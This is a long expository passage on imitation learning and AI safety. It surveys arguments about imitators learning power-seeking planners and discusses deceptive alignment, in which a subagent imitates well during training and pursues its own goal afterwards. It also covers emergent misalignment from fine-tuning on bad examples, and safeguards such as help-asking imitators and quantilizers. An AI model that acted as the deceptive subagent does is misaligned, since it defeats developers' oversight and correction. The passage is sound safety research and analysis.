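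People plan, so a system that copies their decisions well has probably learned something like planning. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), the machine learning researcher David Krueger argued that such a system probably won't learn the exact process people use. A person may plan only so far ahead, or care less about a goal once it is mostly met, and the system may learn to plan without these limits. It could then seek power because power helps with most long-term goals. Krueger was unsure how much this mattered. He noted that the copying mistakes might be harmless, and that developers could choose a type of model that can't represent planning.

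Cohen and Hutter reply that the data would rule out the unlimited planner. No person in the data ever took over the world to make sure of finishing a task. A system that can plan that well should also be able to tell human plans from optimal ones.

The dispute depends on whether a limited and an unlimited planner make different predictions about the recorded decisions. Suppose they differ on one decision in 1,000, and in those cases the limited planner gives the person's actual choice a probability of 0.9, while the unlimited one gives it 0.01. Then 10,000 decisions include ten such cases. Each favours the limited planner by a factor of 90, and together they favour it by a factor of more than $10^{19}$. But if the two planners make the same predictions throughout the data, the data favour neither, and the system may learn whichever is simpler.

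Cohen and Hutter think the difference would show constantly, because even thorough human work looks nothing like unlimited optimisation. That seems right for a planner powerful enough to take over the world from an office desk, but one with only an office worker's abilities might write much the same emails as the worker, whether or not its goals had limits. The difference would then appear only when the planner had an opportunity that no worker in the data had. Krueger has suggested that a neural network might learn general planning suddenly and the human limits on it only later, which would make part of training dangerous.

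Christiano distinguishes systems that optimise because they imitate from systems that imitate because they optimise. The first kind plans because the people in its data plan. The second has some goal and imitates people because that serves the goal. He expects real systems to be messier than either. Existing language models looked to him like the first kind, because they solved problems much more readily when imitating a person solving one than when they needed the solution to predict a person. He did not think anyone could work out in advance when this would change. One reason to expect a change is that a human brain is very complicated, so a general reasoner that works out what people will do might be simpler than a direct model of a person.

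The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that a system able to simulate human planning must contain a planner, which might seek control over people. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning subroutine only turns a goal, a list of available actions and a model of their effects into a plan. If the system is predicting how a manager would get some computers built, the subroutine may produce the emails that the manager would send. No computers get built unless something sends those emails, and sending them would only be doing what the manager would do.

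The hardest case to rule out is a system that imitates people only as a means to another goal and behaves well only until training ends. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019 as deceptive alignment. Their examples were reinforcement learners, and Cohen and Hutter adapted the argument to imitators. Suppose one part of the network becomes a "subagent" with a goal unrelated to imitation. If poor imitation would cause training to alter the subagent, its best plan is to imitate well during training and pursue its own goal afterwards. Such a network could have the same loss as one that only imitates, so a test on held-out examples would not distinguish them.

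Cohen and Hutter doubt that a subagent would come to make such a plan. It would have to represent its outputs as affecting a world that continues after the current calculation, but during training, a simpler picture in which they affect only the calculation works just as well. Cohen and Hutter accept that a good copier must model the outside world, but they consider it a large extra step to model how its own internal choices affect that world. They reply similarly to Yudkowsky's older suggestion that the part of a predictor that directs its attention might seize resources to predict better. This reasoning is less convincing for language models, whose training text includes descriptions of how developers train and deploy them.

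Cohen and Hutter also argue that training would gradually eliminate the subagent. To imitate well, the network needs a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the subagent is useful only for passing that answer on, which a fixed connection could do equally well. Training should therefore put the subagent's parameters to better use, such as spotting exceptions. The subagent can't prevent this, because it can only pass the answer on or block it, and neither lets it control how training changes its parameters. Cohen and Hutter expect the subagent to decay even if it shares parameters with the part that imitates. They compare it to a network that learns to identify both images and music, then gradually loses its skill with music when training continues on images alone.

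They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. It also doesn't establish how quickly training would remove a subagent, so one might still be present when the developer stops training.

Two other objections depend on how the predictor explains where its data came from. In 2016 Christiano imagined a predictor that considers many possible explanations for its data. One is that intelligent beings in another world are broadcasting the data and plan to insert a harmful "mistake" at a crucial moment. He thought this was possible but not likely for the systems people will end up building. Cohen and Hutter reply that there is a simpler explanation. If the beings choose which world to imitate from among those worth exploiting, the predictor can assume that the data came directly from one of those worlds, without the beings.

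The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a text predictor that treats its own recent outputs as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI and continues it. Cohen and Hutter answer that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so a copy of an author wouldn't produce a working plan. This is a good reply about extinction, but it is weaker for smaller crimes, because some authors do know how to commit them.

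### Rare errors

The second step of the argument requires the imitator to copy people well, and developers usually measure this by an average. Suppose a copy matches its demonstrator, except that one action in a million is a disastrous one the demonstrator would never take. KL(demonstrator ‖ copy), the divergence that behaviour cloning minimises, is then about 0.000001, which is too small to notice in an ordinary test. Over a billion actions, the copy would take about 1,000 disastrous ones. The reverse divergence, KL(copy ‖ demonstrator), is infinite, but measuring it requires knowing how likely the demonstrator would be to take each action the copy takes.

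Unrelated slips are more likely to cause accidents than to cause a takeover. If taking control required ten unrelated slips, each with a probability of one in 1,000, all ten would happen on average once in $10^{30}$ attempts. The danger comes from single actions that do irreparable harm, and from errors coordinated by something such as a subagent.

Larger errors are also possible, because the guarantee Christiano describes on Arbital holds only for a perfect copy, and a learner's best copy may be as bad as the robot that always drops the blocks. Greater general ability doesn't ensure a good copy, since a machine can surpass people in many respects and still fall short in others. Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to systems advanced enough to imitate people well, but they offer no test for identifying such systems.

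### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator to keep disasters unlikely if they would be unlikely with the human demonstrator in control. Earlier guarantees assumed that the task could restart, as if a driver received a new car after every crash. Their guarantee covers an imitator that learns while it acts and cannot start over.

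The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator and gives each a weight for how plausible it is. Each time the demonstrator acts, the models that predicted the action well gain weight. At every step, the imitator takes seriously any model whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all the heavier ones, where $\alpha$ is a small number that the designer chooses. If $h$ is everything that has happened so far and $\Pi_h$ is the set of models it takes seriously, the imitator chooses action $a$ by itself with probability

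$$\pi_{\text{copy}}(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi' \in \Pi_h} \pi'(a \mid h)$$

When the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

Suppose that one plausible model of a driver brakes at an amber light 90% of the time and another 60%. The car takes each action by itself with the lower of the two models' probabilities, so it brakes 60% of the time, drives on 10% of the time, and asks the driver the remaining 30% of the time. If the 90% model is right, the car drives on 13% of the time overall, against the driver's 10%. As long as the true model is in the set of plausible models, no action is more than twice as likely at a given step as it would be with the demonstrator in charge, so an action that the demonstrator would never take has a probability of zero. A model that contains a treacherous subagent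 can't cause a disaster by itself, because the imitator uses the true model's lower probability.

Cohen and colleagues illustrated the method with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator considered about half a million models of her. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it consulted her an average of about 487 times. No client left in any of 20 runs. After 1,000 steps of one run, the plausible models gave one recommendation probabilities ranging from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator cautiously used the lowest.

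The general guarantee has demanding assumptions. One of the candidate models must match the demonstrator exactly. The designer must set $\alpha$ well below $w$, the true model's initial weight, without knowing which model is true. The true model then stays in the set throughout with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. The world must also respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. Cohen and colleagues admit that an exact match is unrealistic in many settings, and hope that a close approximation would be enough.

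The proof also limits how often the imitator asks. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

Because the total is finite, the probability of asking must shrink towards zero, although the imitator may never stop asking entirely. The bound on the total can be enormous. In the restaurant example, with equal starting weights, the right-hand side is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, while the left-hand side can't exceed 32,768. The bound on disasters contains the same large factor. It guarantees that events become less likely under the imitator as they become less likely under the demonstrator, but only very slowly. With the restaurant figures, it gives no useful limit for a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance under the demonstrator.

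A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post that presented the method, showed that some of these questions are unavoidable. Suppose a million models start out equally plausible, and at almost every decision just one wrong model disagrees with the true one. Each question eliminates only one model, so the imitator may need about a million questions. It can't safely follow the majority instead of asking, because all the wrong models may agree on the same catastrophic action at some unknown decision. Cohen agreed but thought such a case unrealistic. If each question eliminated half the remaining models, about 20 questions would be enough.

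Another commenter proposed that the imitator could ask for help less often if it assumed a limit on the total weight of treacherous models. It would act alone whenever one action led the other by more than that limit. The number of questions would then depend mainly on the ratio of the limit to the true model's weight. The first commenter replied that this ratio could still be astronomically large, and that running many models could take far more computation than running one. He also doubted that waiting for help is always safe, since many systems might stop to ask at the same time.

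Less rigorous versions are more practical. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues in which a learner became more robust by handing control to the demonstrator when several trained imitators disagreed enough. This method has no comparable proof, because the imitators may all share the same mistake.

### Copying bad examples

Even an exact copy is only as safe as the behaviour in its examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The model then misbehaved across a broad set of test questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

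*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the result and extended it beyond code. The experimenters had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers caused a similar degree of misalignment whichever field they came from, and more than fine-tuning on insecure code did. The experimenters attributed the difference from code to how they had generated the advice. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

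Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misbehaviour varies from question to question. They could partly predict this variation from the original model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing a prompt, before it had learned from any bad examples. Fine-tuning also changed the activations for training prompts and test questions in similar ways. For one narrow training set, they tried different learning schedules but found no strong case of a model that learned the examples equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

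These models learned only by copying, so they had no reward to exploit. The results don't refute Cohen and Hutter, whose argument is about imitating people in general. A person who gives others insecure code or dangerous medical advice may well behave badly in other ways, and the model may have learned to imitate that sort of person. GPT-4o, rather than a person, wrote the wrong advice. The spread of bad behaviour isn't unique to copying, because Jose and Stastny saw something similar after reinforcement learning taught a model to cheat on coding tests.

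The experiments do suggest that a developer can't predict a copy's behaviour by checking what its examples cover. Examples of bad advice about car maintenance don't determine how the model should answer questions on other subjects. Many policies fit the examples equally well, and what the model learned earlier influences which one it adopts.

These results also bear on Cohen and Hutter's reply to Krueger, which relied partly on a system preferring one account of all its data to an account with special exceptions. The fine-tuned models did extend a pattern beyond the subject where they had learned it. That tendency helps when nearly all the examples show decent behaviour, but it also lets a few thousand bad examples at the end of training affect behaviour well beyond their own subject.

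## Can a system copy people by maximising a learned score?

Reinforcement learning can train a mimic if the reward measures how closely the learner resembles the demonstrator. A developer trains a discriminator, a model that distinguishes the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, and rewards the learner when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the demonstrator's. In simulated walking tasks, this method needed far fewer demonstrations than behaviour cloning but a lot of practice. The learned reward may differ from the demonstrator's goal, so the learner copies mistakes as well as skills and usually can't surpass the demonstrator. If the learner can't match the demonstrator, practice can teach it which differences matter, provided the discriminator isn't sensitive to those that don't. Language models have recently learned to reason through this method from example answers alone,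 and on some tasks they did about as well as models trained with an automatic checker.

### Matching the driver's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remarked that they could drive competently but couldn't write down a reward for driving well. Such a reward would have to weigh speed against following distance, choice of lane and much else. They assumed instead that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights:

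$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$$

Each feature $\phi_i(s)$ is a number between 0 and 1. For example, it might be 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected total reward then depends only on how much of each feature it collects:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big] = w\cdot\mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

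where $\gamma$ discounts later moments. If $\mu_E$ stands for the driver's feature totals, which the developer estimates from the recordings, the method works as follows:

1. Start with any policy and measure its feature totals.
2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the driver beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is no more than a small number $\varepsilon$.
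4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Suppose the driver spends 70% of the time in the right lane and 30% in the middle lane, and the shares of time spent in each lane are the only features. The first policy always keeps to the middle lane. The weights that best separate the driver from this policy reward the right lane and penalise the middle one, so reinforcement learning produces a second policy that never leaves the right lane. No weights now score the driver above both policies, so the method stops. To match the driver, the system picks one of the two policies at random before each trip, with a 70% chance of picking the right-lane policy.

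Matching the features guarantees nearly the driver's reward, even though nobody knows the true weights $w^*$. If the copy $\tilde\pi$ has feature totals within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the driver's, then

$$|w^*\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi) - w^*\cdot\mu_E| \;\le\; \|w^*\|\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\| \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

The first inequality holds because the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The second holds because Abbeel and Ng scale the weights so that $w^*$ has a length of at most 1. The guarantee covers only what the features record. The driver in the example changes lanes and the copy never does, so a driver who cared about lane changes might be unhappy with the copy. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the possible loss grows in proportion to the error in that approximation.

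According to the theory, the number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of possible situations. Abbeel and Ng tested this on a grid of 16,384 squares, divided into 64 regions with one feature each. Their method came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while a learner that repeated the expert's recorded actions needed far more. The features helped their method because the true reward was the same everywhere within a region.

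They also drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. They ran the method for 30 rounds on each style, then looked through the resulting policies and picked one. The method copied dangerous driving as readily as careful driving. In the "nice" style, the demonstrator never hit another car and the copy was in a collision 0.01% of the time. In the "nasty" style, where the aim was to hit as many cars as possible, the demonstrator was in a collision 11.7% of the time and the copy 13.3%.

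### A classifier of human-like behaviour

On Arbital, Christiano describes the "reward" in step 2 as a classifier. It gives high scores to whatever the demonstrator does more than the policies found so far do, and the learner then looks for a policy that the classifier will label as the demonstrator's. He concludes that the method can never outperform the expert and will reproduce every quirk that a weighted sum of the features can measure.

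His conclusion follows from the objective, which is a game between the learner and whoever picks the reward:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\big[J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi, r)\big]$$

Here $J(\pi, r)$ is the expected total of reward $r$ under policy $\pi$, $\pi_E$ is the expert, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate rewards. The learner picks the policy that minimises its largest shortfall from the expert across all the candidates. In Abbeel and Ng's set-up, the weights can be positive or negative, so every candidate $r$ has an opposite, $-r$. A learner that beats the expert under $r$ falls short by the same amount under $-r$. The largest shortfall is therefore zero only if the learner equals the expert under every candidate. If a feature records late braking and the driver brakes late, the copy will brake late too.

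A designer can get round this limit in two ways, both of which rely on the designer's judgement. One is to pick a single policy from the collection, as Abbeel and Ng did with their simulated car. If the driver in the lane example wanted to stay in the right lane and strayed by mistake, the policy that never leaves that lane is better than the driver. The other is to restrict the candidate rewards. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe a variant by Syed and Schapire in which no weight can be negative. The designer decides in advance which features are good or bad, and the learner can then beat the expert on all of them at once.

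Christiano also explains why each round must take account of all the earlier policies. If the classifier compared the driver with only the latest policy, it might penalise too much time in the right lane until the learner moved to the middle lane, then penalise too much time there, and so on in a loop.

### Adversarial imitation

A weighted sum of hand-picked features may be too crude to capture what an expert does. Ho and Ermon replaced it with a neural network. In their method, usually called GAIL, the discriminator $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a recorded moment, with state $s$ and action $a$, came from the learner and not the expert. Apart from an optional bonus for varied behaviour, which they used in only one of nine tasks, the objective is

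$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big]$$

Training the discriminator raises this quantity by pushing $D$ towards 1 on the learner's moments and towards 0 on the expert's. The learner receives a reward of $-\log D(s,a)$. If a state-action pair appears twice as often in the learner's driving as in the expert's, the best discriminator gives it a probability of 2/3 and the reward is 0.41. If it appears half as often, the probability is 1/3 and the reward is 1.10. Reinforcement learning therefore moves the learner towards what it does less often than the expert. Training alternates between the two networks, as in generative adversarial networks, which produce realistic images by training a generator against a discriminator.

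This also deals with compounding error. The careful driver rarely drove at the edge of the road, so the discriminator classifies a car there as the learner's, and the reward is low until the car steers back. The learner can find the correction by practising, without having seen it demonstrated.

Ho and Ermon tested the method on simulated bodies. Their experts were themselves policies that they had trained by reinforcement learning on the true score, and each demonstration contained about 50 recorded moments. The table gives the average true scores for some of the tasks:

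| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | Behaviour cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,614 |
| Four-legged walker | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 10,362 |
| Arm reaching for a target | 4 | −4.1 | −11.0 | −67.2 |

The humanoid copies' higher scores are only weak evidence that they outperformed their expert, because the expert's own score varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 1,751. The arm was the only task where cloning made better use of the demonstrations.

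This method needs few demonstrations but a lot of practice. The first humanoid copy learned from about 4,000 recorded moments and 75 million moments of its own practice, roughly as much as reinforcement learning on the true score would have needed. That much practice is feasible in a simulator, but hardly on a public road. Ho and Ermon suggested starting from a cloned policy to speed up learning.

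With the best possible discriminator, the learner minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its behaviour and the expert's. This is one of the measures under which the best copy of the block-stacking person drops the pile every time. Adding practice and a neural network doesn't remove that problem, because the learner is still trained to resemble the expert.

### Is the learned reward the person's goal?

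A more ambitious interpretation of inverse reinforcement learning is that the learned reward is the person's goal. But many rewards fit the same behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins by characterising the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal.

Suppose a driver always avoids a toll bridge. The driver may dislike paying or may dislike heights, and every recorded trip is equally good evidence for both. The two explanations imply different routes once the bridge becomes free. More recordings of the same trips can't show which explanation is right, but a recording from a toll-free day might.

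Mistakes make the problem harder. A driver who brakes late may enjoy it or may have slow reactions, and we can't tell which without assuming something about how well the driver acts on their preferences. Without that assumption, even opposite goals can fit the same behaviour, because someone who always takes the best action for one reward behaves exactly like someone who always takes the worst action for the negative of that reward.

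Abbeel and Ng's fifth driving style shows the difference between the two readings. The demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, which led to frequent crashes. The reward used to produce the chosen copy gave collisions a small positive weight of 0.009, as though the driver had wanted them. This weight is reasonable for a classifier, since a policy that avoided crashes would be easy to tell from this driver, but it is wrong as an account of the driver's goal. Abbeel and Ng say that their guarantee depends on matching the features, not on recovering the reward.

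Ho and Ermon proved that learning a reward from an expert and then maximising it can amount to pure mimicry. If inverse reinforcement learning places no limits on the reward, and a standard reinforcement learner that is also rewarded for varied behaviour then maximises it, the resulting policy takes each action in each state exactly as often as the expert does. With a limited set of recordings, such exact matching would also keep the policy out of any situation that the expert happened not to enter, so Ho and Ermon used a looser measure of fit.

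The discriminator in adversarial imitation is also a poor record of a goal. Once the learner matches the expert perfectly, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, so every action earns the same reward and a new learner trained on that reward would learn nothing. During training, the reward only indicates how the current learner differs from the expert. By contrast, a fixed reward used as the goal has to score behaviour correctly even far from the examples, where Goodhart's law applies fully.

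### When the expert is out of reach

The arguments so far assume that the learner could in principle do what the expert did. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues drop this assumption in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025). Their examples include a self-driving car that can't read hand gestures at a junction and a humanoid robot whose joints don't move like a person's.

Such a learner cannot avoid every mistake, so it has to learn which ones do the least harm. The behaviour cloning loss does not distinguish a mistake that leads to a slightly slow start from one that leaves the car stuck in the middle of the junction. A learner that practises is trained on what follows its mistakes. With a learned reward, a mistake lowers the total reward more if it is followed by many situations that the discriminator can distinguish from the expert's, so training favours mistakes from which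 the learner can return to something like the expert's course.

Practising from the beginning of a task can be impractically slow, because a learner that acts at random may never reach the later stages. A common shortcut in simulators is to restart the learner in the middle of a demonstration and let it practise from there. If the learner can match the expert, this can cut the practice needed exponentially.

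The shortcut may mislead a system that can't reach the starting position by itself. A robot restarted in mid-air, halfway through a backflip, may learn to finish the flip and land. That is useless if it can't jump high enough to reach that position, and the practice may even make it worse in positions that it can reach. A system can also reach the right position but be unable to continue from there. For example, a robot arm can bring a peg close to a hole, as a person would, and then fail to insert it because it has no sense of touch.

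Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add restart states from other recordings, such as clumsy attempts by a robot with the same body. These recordings need not show good behaviour, because the reward still comes from comparison with the expert. The extra states only give the learner places to practise that it can reach. Ideally they cover every state that the best policy within the learner's abilities would visit. The relevant measure is the share of time that policy spends in a state divided by the share the recordings spend there. If the policy spends 10% of its time in a state and the recordings spend 1%, the ratio is 10. The largest such ratio determines how useful the recordings are.

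Some assumption about the task is unavoidable. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, a learner that can't match its expert needs a number of trials or questions of the order of $2^T$ for a task of $T$ steps, which is about a billion for 30 steps. Their own guarantee, for unlimited demonstrations and restarts from the expert's states, limits the shortfall in true reward to

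$$T\varepsilon_\Pi + T^2\varepsilon + T\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{R}|}{n}}$$

The last term shrinks as the number of rounds $n$ grows, and more practice reduces $\varepsilon$, the error in the search for a policy. The first term comes from the limits of the policies available to the learner. It depends on $\varepsilon_\Pi$, the gap between the best improvement that any choice of actions could bring at the expert's states and the best that the learner's own policies can bring, in the worst case over all candidate rewards. This gap is zero even for a robot that acts quite differently from the expert, if it can earn as much reward. However, $\varepsilon_\Pi$ can be as large as $T$, and then the guarantee is empty. It also does not reflect whether a policy can recover from its own mistakes, which matters a good deal for a robot moving near a cliff.

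In the main experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a small maze. The expert took the top corridor, and a block forced the learner to use the bottom one. The expert could earn a reward of 1.0 and the learner at most 0.9. Three versions of the same method differed only in where the learner restarted: at the entrance, at states from the expert's runs, or at states from runs through the bottom corridor. Only the third solved the maze. In an easier variant, a time limit kept the learner out of the second half of the maze, and the learner again learned faster when it restarted from states it could reach than from the expert's states.

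The experimenters also altered the bodies of a simulated humanoid and a four-legged robot, for instance by making the humanoid's right thigh 50% larger and changing the range of its knee. This made it physically impossible to restart the learner in the expert's states. The learner learned faster when restarted from runs by a robot with the altered body than when it started from the beginning each time. Behaviour cloning did poorly throughout.

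Two features of the maze experiment make the method look better than it is. First, the extra recordings came from the best policy available to the learner, which the experimenters obtained by training a robot with reinforcement learning in the blocked maze. A developer who had such a policy would have little need to imitate anyone. Second, the discriminator received only the robot's horizontal position, because the vertical position would have revealed which corridor the robot was in. The experimenters had therefore decided that finishing the maze mattered and the route didn't. Without a choice of this kind, a discriminator can base its score on something only the expert can do, such as collecting a star in one of Christiano's video game examples, and the learner may waste its effort on that.

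### Language models that learn from answers

Many collections of expert answers omit the reasoning behind them. Supervised fine-tuning on such answers teaches a model to produce the answer directly, and many tasks lack the automatic checker that ordinary reinforcement learning needs. A learned reward suits this case because it can score the final answer and let the model find its own reasoning.

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained one language model in two roles. As the policy, the model reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic, it compares the policy's answer with an expert's and must either pick out the expert's or declare a tie. The policy earns a reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and usually a smaller one for a tie. The tie option matters towards the end of training, when the two answers are about equally good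 and a critic without it would be guessing.

They used a make-24 number game like Chu and colleagues' card game, a broad set of mathematics problems called DeepMath, and poetry. The figures are percentages of correct answers or, for poetry, of poems that OpenAI's GPT-5 preferred to the expert's:

| Task and model size | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Learned critic | Automatic checker |
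|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number game, 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | none exists |

The critic recovered most of the benefit of a checker in the number game and more than half of it in mathematics. In the number game, the model learned to try combinations and backtrack when a result was too high, although no demonstration contained such a search. Its accuracy rose to 61.3% when it could reason for twice as long as in training, while the fine-tuned model stayed at 40.7% regardless of reasoning length. In poetry, the model's 25% win rate against the experts was a large improvement, but still well below the roughly 50% that a perfect copy of them would achieve.

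Training the critic on old answers as well as new ones was important, much as Christiano's argument about loops would suggest. Without the old answers, the smaller model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the level of supervised fine-tuning.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that learns its reward from experts' written reasoning instead. After training, developers can reuse the reward to rank a model's answers or to locate the step where an argument goes wrong, but the method requires demonstrations that include the reasoning.

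Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, returned to answers without reasoning and used a separate model as the judge. The reward is the judge's estimate of the probability that the learner's answer came from the reference set. Bou and colleagues argue that cues such as length, formatting and favourite words stop being useful to the judge once the learner has matched them, so a capable judge has to move on to deeper differences.

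Their results on tasks with a known right answer support this. They kept the answer checker out of training and used it only to measure the results. In multiplying four-digit numbers, learners with judges of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters did as well as learners trained with the checker. In a task that combined arithmetic and programming, learners with a 32-billion-parameter judge did better after 4,000 training steps than learners trained with the checker, although the runs with the judge were longer. However, numbers and formulas leave little room for style, so a judge has few superficial cues to rely on in these tasks.

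Bou and colleagues then trained a model to write abstracts of grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health from their titles alone. Scientists and a panel of language models found its abstracts harder to tell from real ones than abstracts written by leading commercial models. The model was rewarded for this resemblance, but an abstract can resemble a real one without describing a project that would work. The judge learned only from examples of successful applications, with no record of how any of the projects turned out.

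## Can a system maximise a score while staying close to human behaviour?

A system can maximise a score while staying near a reference policy, which is usually a model trained to copy people. A quantilizer chooses at random from the best-scoring portion of the actions the reference policy might take, so no action becomes more than a fixed number of times as likely as it was under that policy. KL-regularised reinforcement learning, a common method for language models, subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, but a high enough score can outweigh the penalty. Some recent methods for training models to reason omit it. Both quantilizers and KL regularisation depend on the reference policy rarely doing harm, and a learned copy may give some probability to things no person would do. They also limit useful behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows, so they help little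 when the copy is bad.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer ranks actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top few per cent of some distribution. The distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. Let $f$ be the fraction of the distribution that the system keeps. With $f = 0.1$, the system discards the worst-scoring nine-tenths of what the person might do and draws from the rest. With $f = 1$ it is a mimic, and as $f$ shrinks it approaches a maximiser.

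The kept actions had a total probability of $f$ and must now add up to 1, so the system divides each of their probabilities by $f$. Discarded actions get zero, and an action on the borderline gets something in between. If $q(a)$ is the quantilizer's probability of action $a$, then for every action

$$q(a) \le \frac{p(a)}{f}$$

Now let $c(a)$ be the harm that an action does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

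$$\sum_a q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{f}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a)$$

A quantilizer with $f = 0.1$ therefore causes at most ten times the expected harm of the human-like distribution. This bound holds for every $c$, so nobody has to specify what counts as harm.

No other method gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer under the same guarantee. If the bound must hold for every possible harm, no action's probability can exceed $p(a)/f$, since that action might be the only harmful one. A quantilizer gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as this limit allows, which maximises the expected score. Picking the best of $n$ sampled answers obeys a similar bound, with $n$ in place of $1/f$, because an answer can be picked only if it is among the $n$ samples.

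The bound weakens quickly when the system makes many decisions. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular moves in a row, and a person would make each with probability 0.1. The person would complete the sequence once in ten billion attempts. If each of those moves scores highest, a quantilizer that applies $f = 0.1$ separately at every step will complete it every time. Applying $f = 0.1$ once to whole plans makes the disaster at most ten times as likely as it would be with a person, but leaves much less room to improve each step. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. They also do badly when ordinary human actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences, because the bound then allows ten times an expected harm that is already large.

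An older idea, satisficing, accepts any action that scores well enough. One objection is that a satisficer could build a maximiser and hand it the task, because that would score well enough. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely do this if the human-like distribution gives the action a very low probability.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee also covers overall performance. If the proxy never underrates an action, and overrates the demonstrations by $k$ on average, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected proxy score minus $k/f$. If the proxy can also underrate actions without limit, only pure imitation has such a guarantee. This is because the demonstrations might be good on average thanks to a few excellent actions that the proxy ranks low, and a quantilizer would discard those actions.

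To test the method on three games, Carey ranked recorded runs by the proxy, kept the best, and cloned them. In one game, the designer wanted a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, and a reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with $f = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those was pinball, the only game where the theory offered a guarantee, though the guarantee did not strictly apply because cloning a limited set of runs only approximates a quantilizer. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

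### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

KL-regularised reinforcement learning is much more widely used. The developer trains a policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the proxy reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a language model, $a$ is a whole response. This is the order of KL divergence that becomes infinite if the system does anything the reference policy never does.

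To find the best policy, write the divergence out as a sum and bring the reward inside the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} \;=\; -\beta\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}$$

The denominator on the right isn't yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, gives

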